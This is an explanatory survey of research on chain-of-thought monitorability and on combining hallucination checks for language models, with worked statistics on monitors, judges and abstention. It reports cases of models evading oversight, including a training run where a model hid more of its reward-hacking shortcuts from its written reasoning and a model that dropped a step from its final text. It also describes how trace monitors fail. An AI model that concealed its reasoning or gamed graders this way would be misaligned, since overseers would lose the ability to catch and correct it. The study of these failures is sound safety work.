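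Chains of thought are informative partly because models need them for long calculations. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measures this limit by *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest sequence of computation between states that people can read. The paper applies the measure to DiffusionGemma, which drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it over as many as 48 rounds. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is about 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if the states between rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the model did equally well on benchmarks when it could pass only a few likely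 tokens per position from one round to the next, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final text.

The final text can omit a step that mattered. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In one case, the model first wrote the number ending in 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

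A monitor may also find a faithful trace too technical to follow, or fail to recognise a mistake in it. Monitorability therefore depends on who reads the trace and what they are looking for, as well as on how accurately the trace reports the model's reasoning.

### Three kinds of monitorability test

Guan and colleagues published a set of monitorability tests in 2025. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, used six of them, giving the monitor the trace and some context about the task but not the final answer. There are three kinds:

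- *Intervention tests* add something to the prompt that may influence the answer, such as a hint or a note about the user's preferences. The monitor has to detect from the trace whether the addition changed the model's behaviour.
- *Process tests* use problems with known routes to a solution. In one set of physics questions, every solution depends on certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which ones the model applied.
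- *Outcome-property tests* ask the monitor to predict something about the final response. In one test, the model has to answer questions about a chart, but the image is missing. The monitor predicts whether the model will admit this or answer as if it had seen the chart.

Intervention tests resemble the hint tests described earlier, but they also penalise a monitor for flagging answers that the hint did not affect.

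These tests work only if the model sometimes does what the monitor is looking for. Engels and colleagues left out five sets of intervention questions because DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4 did not respond enough to the interventions. They also left out the missing-chart test because DiffusionGemma never gave a misleading answer. On the remaining tests, the two models were about equally monitorable.

### The g-mean

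For intervention and outcome-property tests, the usual score is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, or g-mean. This is the same measure as Hase and Potts's *G*, since sensitivity is another name for recall.

Suppose a hint influenced 50 answers and had no effect on another 50. The monitor flags 40 of the first group and 25 of the second, so its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.5. The g-mean is √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63.

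A monitor that flags half of all cases at random has an expected sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, for a g-mean of about 0.5, so a g-mean of 0.63 is only modestly better than guessing. Readers also need to check which version of the score a paper uses, because Engels and colleagues plot the square of the g-mean, which would be 0.40 for a monitor with a g-mean of 0.63 and 0.25 for random flagging.

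Process tests measure only sensitivity. Van Deventer and colleagues score a monitor by the share of correct responses for which it finds at least one complete solution path. A monitor could therefore score very well by overclaiming, for example by listing every theorem it can generate.

### Four properties of a trace

Researchers sometimes treat evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that each needs its own evidence. They distinguish four properties:

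| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the observer see a trace? | Access to the trace |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | Activations that contain the stated reasoning and affect the output |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the property of interest? | Accuracy above a baseline on new cases |
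| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers trace the behaviour to a compact part of the model? | An intervention on that part that changes the behaviour predictably |

The last property is stricter than faithfulness in one respect, because a computation can be real but spread across much of the network. Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property does not establish another.

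### A jury with the reference answer

In the first study, models analysed code for security vulnerabilities. The main model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and there were 200 tasks.

Li and colleagues first looked for internal evidence of the reasoning. They fed the model's explanations back to it and trained probes to detect whether each explanation contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that used only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

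An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. The researchers suppressed variation in the activations along the direction the probe used to detect that a vulnerability had been identified. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same for each of five random directions changed it in 5 to 11. It also removed the step identifying the vulnerability from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained that step. The direction seems to have some effect on the answer, but the difference in verdicts was of borderline statistical significance, and a program could compare the verdicts before and after the intervention in only 36 of the 59 cases.

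They then tested a jury of three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. Each juror received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. A majority vote on each part of the analysis determined whether the jury classed it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The table compares the jury with a rule that calls every analysis correct:

| Model that wrote the analysis | Jury, three labels | "Always correct", three labels | Jury, correct or not | "Always correct", correct or not |
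|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 42% | 53% | 66% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 65% | 74% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 55% | 62% | 66% | 62% |

With three labels, the jury did worse than the rule for every model. With two, it did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its main fault was leniency. It classed only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and most of the rest as partially correct. Stricter instructions made the jury too harsh, and it accepted almost nothing.

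In one case, the model produced an incorrect argument that a C program could write past the end of its memory buffer. According to the argument, the function that measures the text would stop early at a null character, which marks the end of a string in C, so the program would reserve too little space. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same character, so the space is sufficient. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human experts rejected it.

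These results are probably worse than the jury would achieve in ordinary use, because the researchers chose test cases on which monitors tend to fail. Even so, a second expert who received the same material as the jury did better, agreeing moderately with the original human labels on DeepSeek-14B's analyses (Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The jury's kappa was about 0.15 with either person.

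This study shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant material, so its failure is not evidence that a trace is unfaithful. A developer who assumed that it was might train the model to write longer explanations when the problem was the monitor. The study does not show that the traces were faithful.

### A rule that reads only the answer

The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions and a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose the hinted option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint.

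GPT-5.4 then judged whether the hint had changed the answer in 22 cases. The hint had changed it in 11 of them. The model received the question, trace, final answer and correct answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 85 to 100%.

Identifying the cases where the hint had changed the answer did not require the trace. The model gave the hinted option in all of those cases and the correct option in all the others, so a rule that flagged hinted answers and ignored the reasoning also scored 22 out of 22.

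Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the hint took effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

*R* = (*m*(patched) − *m*(hinted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(hinted))

Here *m* is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one. If *m* is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then *R* is 3/6, so patching restored half of the original preference. A site responsible for the hint's influence should show more restoration when the answer changed than when it did not. The researchers found this difference in one of seven tests, and it disappeared when they tested the selected sites further.

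The monitor's perfect score didn't show how the hint worked or whether the traces were faithful. About 73% of the traces in a selected group mentioned the professor, but a trace that does so may still misdescribe the professor's influence.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links in the argument they have tested and which they assume. A university auditing a tutoring assistant could use this study to justify flagging swayed answers with the monitor in similar cases, but not to justify showing students the traces as accounts of how the assistant reached its answers.

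### The output-only baseline

A trace monitor's score is hard to interpret without the score of a monitor that reads only the output. If an output-only monitor had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 each, its g-mean would also be 0.7. The trace monitor in the earlier example, with a g-mean of 0.63, would then perform worse than the output-only monitor.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use *uplift* to mean a monitor's improvement from access to the trace. They recommend testing monitors with the model's actions alone, the trace alone, and the full context. In the professor study, the uplift was zero because the answer-only rule was already perfect.

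To test whether a chain of thought helps a monitor detect an influence such as a hint, testers need cases in which the same answer can occur with and without that influence. For example, they could include questions on which the model chooses the hinted option even without the hint. A monitor that saw only the answer could not distinguish these from questions on which the hint changed the answer.

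*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, examined coding agents for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the program that grades the work without doing the task as intended. It found that monitoring the reasoning of frontier models such as o3-mini could be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. GPT-4o was able to monitor o3-mini's reasoning, although it is the weaker model.

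### The Gemini 4 Argon training accident

Training can make a chain of thought less informative without improving the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives further details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its results do not describe Argon itself.

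During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often it used terms related to reward hacking. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, a 26% increase. It would have taken about 11 of them silently at the start and 46 at the end. Anyone judging progress by the words in the traces would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

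The change also limits what a trace monitor can achieve. A monitor that depends on the model mentioning its shortcuts could catch at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. With a specificity of 0.9 throughout, its highest possible g-mean would fall from 0.89 to 0.76. A monitor that also examined the code might catch some of the shortcuts the model doesn't mention.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

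### What developers report

In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a position paper on monitorability. According to TNW (2026), a technology news site, the researchers asked developers to report monitorability results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. They also wanted developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

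Davies and Bearman examined what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of traces | Reported, with its own measures | Reported, with its own measures | Reported on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | A score for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit | Some evaluations | No systematic results in its safety reports |
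| Detection of harmful behaviour | Results on several adversarial datasets and sabotage tests | Results for monitors with different access, including adversarial tests | Results from simulated work environments and other tests |
| Uplift from the trace | Comparison with and without reasoning on a sabotage test | Reported since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Actions only, trace only and both |

They rated all three companies' disclosures as full on uplift and partial on everything else, including model architecture details and outside access to raw traces. They also say that at least one developer has reported every indicator, but this counts partial reports for everything except uplift.

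OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and lower faithfulness in some scenarios. Astra can do many more tasks without a reasoning trace. Press reports suggest that it repeats some of its internal processing before writing each token, which would let it do more reasoning that does not appear in the trace, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI released the model anyway, which suggests that disclosure alone does not protect monitorability.

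Google DeepMind describes Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its stronger models' scores for unfaithful thinking are improving in internal evaluations.

Developers also report *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should contain. A model probably needs high controllability to mislead a monitor deliberately, though high controllability doesn't make a trace unfaithful. Google found that Argon's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's after accounting for trace length. However, Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, so Argon's controllability could still be high.

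The largest omission is results that outsiders can compare. The companies define faithfulness and legibility differently and test monitors on different tasks, mostly with private evaluations. None reports a full set of faithfulness tests covering justifications written after the fact, traces that help the model without describing its computation, and information hidden in the wording. Davies and Bearman want developers to report such results from before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether training had made the traces less faithful. They also ask developers to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use.

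Their five priority indicators do not include the training pressures that can cause these problems. Outsiders often cannot verify information about these pressures, and companies treat training details as commercially sensitive. Under this scheme, a developer could report worse monitoring results without disclosing that a training penalty had affected the model's reasoning.

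## Combining checks: shared blind spots, false alarms and abstention

The table shows which errors each kind of check can detect when it works as designed. "Caught" means the check has the information it needs, "sometimes" means detection depends on the case, and "missed" means the check has no reliable way to detect the error. The grounding column is for cases where the source covers the question.

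| Error | Input-only | Form and execution | Agreement across samples | Grounding | Cross-input consistency | Explanation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | Sometimes: probes detect missing facts | Missed: an invention can be well formed | Sometimes: inventions may vary | Caught: the source is silent | Sometimes: inventions may conflict | Sometimes: the stated basis may prove false |
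| Slip that varies between samples | Sometimes: predicts risk, not which answer is wrong | Sometimes: finds false equations and crashes | Caught: the samples differ | Sometimes: the source must cover the slip | Sometimes: the slip may break a relation | Missed: a slip can be honestly reported |
| Repeated confident error | Sometimes: some topics are known to be risky | Sometimes: the error may break a formal rule | Missed: the samples agree | Sometimes: the source must contain the fact | Sometimes: related answers may conflict | Missed: the model may report its false belief |
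| Malformed output | Missed: there is no output yet | Caught: a parser rejects it | Sometimes: other samples may be well formed | Missed: broken text can be supported | Missed: compares content | Missed: concerns reasons |
| Answer to another question | Sometimes: the prompt may look ambiguous | Missed: the text is valid | Sometimes: the misreading may vary | Sometimes: the check must also read the question | Sometimes: the answer may not follow a changed question | Missed: the reasons may be genuine |
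| Contradiction of the source | Missed: does not use the answer | Missed: a wrong number can have the right format | Sometimes: the samples may vary | Caught: compares the two | Sometimes: the answer may not follow an edited source | Sometimes: a citation may prove false |
| False source | Sometimes: two sources may conflict | Missed: the text is valid | Missed: every sample copies the source | Missed: the answer matches | Missed: all answers follow the source | Missed: the citation is honest |
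| Hidden influence on the answer | Sometimes: planted instructions may stand out | Missed: the text is valid | Missed: all samples share the prompt | Sometimes: the answer may also lack support | Sometimes: the test must remove the right cue | Sometimes: the test must include the right cue |
| Wrong reasoning honestly reported | Sometimes: the problem may look hard | Sometimes: finds false equations | Sometimes: other samples may reason differently | Sometimes: the source may contradict the result | Sometimes: a bad rule may give conflicting answers | Missed: the report is accurate |

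A false source is especially hard to detect when several models work in sequence. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) points out that once one stage corrupts the text, the next stage's output agrees with the corrupted version and passes that stage's grounding check. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) finds that repeated confident errors are harder to detect even by following how a single answer develops.

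### Joint misses

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%, and the second check catches no additional errors.

Two checks miss the same errors when they depend on the same kind of evidence. For example, 80% of a model's errors might vary between samples, while the model repeats the other 20% confidently. An agreement check and a token-probability check could both catch all the varying errors and miss all the repeated ones. Using both checks would then catch 80% of errors, the same as using either alone.

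Most real cases fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two models both fail into two terms, and the same formula applies to any two checks:

joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 20%, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, so a modest correlation of 0.3 raises it from 4% to 8.8%.

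*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured two checks together. The researchers put 346 false statements into a sequence of four models that acted as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. A GPT-4o judge and a retrieval-based check then looked for these statements after each stage:

| Stage | Judge missed | Retrieval missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
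| Researcher | 28.0% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Reviewer | 49.1% | 32.9% | 16.2% | 23.7% |

The two checks' misses looked independent at the first stage. By the last stage, both checks were weaker and their misses had a correlation of about 0.32. One likely reason is that later models worked the false figures into a coherent story, which made the figures harder for either check to isolate.

### Different models, the same mistakes

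A common way to combine checks is to have one language model judge another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs of more accurate models, even those from different companies.

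A judge that works out its own answer and compares will approve an error when it makes the same one. Suppose the judge also gets wrong half of the questions the first model got wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge approves 30% of the first model's errors. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's own company. The grades also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grading model marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

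Adding more models does not necessarily remove shared blind spots. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote does not show which model that is.

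Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation between judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With *φ* = 0.391, they were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of these shared errors may therefore be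 defensible readings.

Choosing a judge from another model family may not do much to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using linear probes to read each model's verdict. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint failures, and the rest follow from the models' individual error rates. Choosing a more accurate judge may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

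Contradictions can prove some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they share an error whichever claim is true. On three datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false. Contradictions of this kind proved only 2 to 11%. In many of the other cases, the models had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be told apart from being right without labels.

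Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The pairwise correlations implied a joint failure rate of about 2.3%. No method that picks one of the 67 answers to each problem could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. With only 17 joint failures, the 5.2% estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval is 3.0 to 8.1%.

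Checks that work in different ways are more likely to complement each other. *Theoria* (2026) tests an argument one rewriting step at a time, and its errors overlapped little with those of judges that assess a whole solution. Requiring both to agree gave a precision of 95 to 96%, 4 to 5 points above any single method, but covered only 42 to 47% of problems. The comparison is small, since only 15 problems produced any errors. Checks with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that they failed in the same places. In tests by Chauhan, combined scorers generally beat the best single judge, but no combination method was best in every case.

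### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong answers but raises false alarms on 10% of the right ones. It flags 180 of the 200 wrong answers and 980 of the 9,800 right ones, so only 180 of its 1,160 flags (about 15.5%) are correct. The check is still informative, because only 20 of the 8,840 answers it passes (0.2%) are wrong.

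Adding a second check with the same rates can make this better or worse, depending on how the system combines the two:

| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Flag if either of two independent checks does | 198 | 1,862 | 9.6% |
| Flag only if both independent checks do | 162 | 98 | 62.3% |
| Two checks that always agree, either rule | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |

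Two checks are "independent" here if their verdicts are statistically independent among the wrong answers and also among the right ones. If both checks tend to flag answers because of the same harmless feature, such as an unusual name, requiring both to flag an answer removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. They estimate that about 2% of references in submitted papers are false. If so, about one in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct, because it caught 91.6% of false references but also flagged 16.1% of real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost the same share of false references (91.1%) but flagged 70.2% of real ones, so only about one in 39 of its flags would be correct.

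The researchers also compared rules for combining searches of three bibliographic databases. Flagging a reference if any one database lacked it caught 83.5% of false references but also flagged 72.9% of real ones, because each database is incomplete. Flagging it only if all three lacked it reduced false alarms to 4.9% of real references, but caught only 25.1% of false ones. Many of the false references it missed were real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue, which a search by title still finds.

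### Ordering checks by cost

A system can save money by running checks in sequence and stopping at the first one that rejects the answer. Suppose check A costs 1 cent and rejects 5% of answers, while check B costs 20 cents and rejects 10%. Running A first costs an average of 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20 cents per answer, and running B first costs 20 + 0.90 × 1 = 20.9 cents. If rejections are independent, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to rejection rate. That check is A, with a ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20, compared with 20 / 0.10 = 200 for B.

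The order of checks should depend on what each one can rule out, as well as how much compute it needs. A parser is a good first check because it needs very little compute and a failure is conclusive. An answer that passes may still be wrong, so it has to go through the later checks. Some systems instead accept any answer that a low-compute check clears, and run the more demanding checks only on the doubtful ones. Later checks can't catch the errors that the first one clears, so if it clears 20% of the errors, at least 20% will reach the user.

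*HALLMARK* includes a system of this kind. A rule-based program compares each reference with databases and marks it as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. It settled 882 of 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five searches for each. Counting references that neither stage settled as flagged, the system caught 99.0% of false references and flagged 3.7% of real ones. When every reference went to Sonnet, with the program as an optional tool, Sonnet caught the same share of false references but flagged 43.1% of real ones.

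These results are probably optimistic because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark's list of error types. In the second stage, Sonnet cleared only 2 of the 237 uncertain references, so flagging all of them without consulting a model would have given almost the same result. Even at the published rates, only about 35% of flags would be correct if 2% of references were false.

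### A two-stage detector for financial answers

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, divide the work differently. Their detector checks answers about companies' financial filings. The first stage decides whether an answer is hallucinated, and the second assigns a type to each one that is. On 4,086 examples, accuracy on the first decision was 95.6%, compared with 80.2% for a detector that did both at once. The results varied by type:

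| Type of error | Original detector: accuracy | Two-stage detector: accuracy | Errors assigned the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 89.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Numerical | 93.2% | 98.9% | 86.3% |
| Wrong entity | 72.9% | 92.3% | 77.9% |
| Temporal | 100.0% | 98.7% | 77.1% |
| Unsupported inference | 89.6% | 94.3% | 74.0% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 76.1% | 96.0% | 45.3% |
| Reasoning error | 68.3% | 94.7% | 16.0% |
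| Instruction drift | 88.6% | 96.9% | 8.6% |

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform in practice. About 89% of the examples were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would have been more accurate than the original one, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the new one. According to the paper's description, the first stage also receives the correct answer, which would not be available in ordinary use. The figures for the original detector are also inconsistent, with one table showing perfect accuracy on temporal errors and another showing that it missed 11.1% of them.

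The last column matters if the system chooses a repair based on the type of error. It might recompute a wrong number but search for more evidence when an inference lacks support. The second stage assigned the right type to only 56.1% of errors, so many would get the wrong repair. Chen and colleagues recommend clearer boundaries between the types.

### From a score to a decision

The best response to a failed check depends on why it failed. If the user asks about a contract but has not supplied it, the system should ask for it. If the contract is available but the search missed the termination clause, the system should retrieve the clause. If the clause contradicts the answer, the model can write a new answer from the clause. If a later amendment conflicts with the clause, the system can escalate the question to a lawyer. If none of these is possible, the system should abstain, that is, give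 no answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) adds that a claim whose support is unknown should never count as supported.

When the reason is less clear, the system can compare expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $100, and a lawyer's review costs $5 and always finds the right answer. Answering directly has an expected cost of 100*p* dollars, where *p* is the probability of error, so the system should escalate to the lawyer when *p* is above 5%. This requires a reliable estimate of *p*, but most checks return only a score, such as an entropy of 0.95, which isn't the probability that the answer is wrong.

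### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its score passes a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of questions the system answers and *selective risk* as the average loss on those answers. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

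*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against confusing selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, with the error rate over all questions. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, its selective risk is 30%, although it gave wrong answers to only 3% of all questions.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, show how to set the threshold using answers already labelled right or wrong. For each candidate threshold *t*, the method counts the *n* labelled answers whose uncertainty score is at most *t*, and calculates their error rate *r*. Because *r* comes from a limited sample, the method adds a safety margin. One version of the resulting upper bound is

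*B*(*t*) = *r* + √(ln(1/*γ*) / (2*n*))

where *γ* is the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The method chooses the highest threshold whose bound does not exceed the target.

Suppose the target is 10% and *γ* is 5%. If 30 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, *r* is 6% and the bound is 11.5%, so the threshold fails. If 60 of 1,000 are wrong, the bound is 9.9% and the threshold passes. A second version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution. It would give about 8% for the smaller sample, so the threshold would pass there too.

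Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one will pass by luck. To allow for this, the theorem fixes *K* thresholds in advance and sets *γ* to *δ*/*K*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the method then either finds no acceptable threshold or chooses one whose true selective risk is within the target. The published experiments instead try every observed score without dividing *δ*, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

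These are four models' results on trivia questions, using semantic entropy as the score and the Clopper–Pearson bound. The researchers split the data into labelled and test halves 100 times:

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage at a 5% target | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Coverage at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
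| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% |

The coverage figures include only splits where the method found a threshold, so Vicuna's 29.9% comes from a single split. Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B but could answer more questions at the 5% target, which suggests that semantic entropy ranked Llama's answers better.

When a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, an entropy threshold can fail to meet a strict error target. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 48 of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers must accept all 600, for an error rate of 8%. With more labelled data, this rate could be estimated more precisely, but it would not fall. A different check, such as grounding, might lower it by catching some of the 48 errors.

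The guarantee also depends on the labels. For the trivia questions, a program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. A comparable rule might accept "30 days' notice" when the reference answer is "60 days' notice", and the method would then control the wrong error rate.

### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, new questions should come from the same mix as the labelled ones, and the model and its settings should stay the same.

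A guarantee on selective risk can fail if the mix of questions changes. Suppose 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are to hard ones, with a 20% error rate. The selective risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If hard questions later make up half of the accepted answers, the risk rises to 11%, although the model and the threshold are unchanged. Even before the change, anyone who asked mostly hard questions faced a much higher risk than 3.8%.

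The same score may also correspond to a different chance of being correct on a new kind of question. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on exam questions and applied it to trivia. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. But its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the other predictor. A threshold chosen for the exam questions could therefore give a very different error rate on trivia. Recalibrating the probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced the gap to 3.1 points.

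The ranking sometimes deteriorates too. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references in the main test, almost all of them to papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025, probably because many of those papers were published after its training data ended. Moving the threshold cannot fully correct a check that treats unfamiliar papers as false. Developers need to keep labelling recent cases to find out whether they can recalibrate the check or must replace it.
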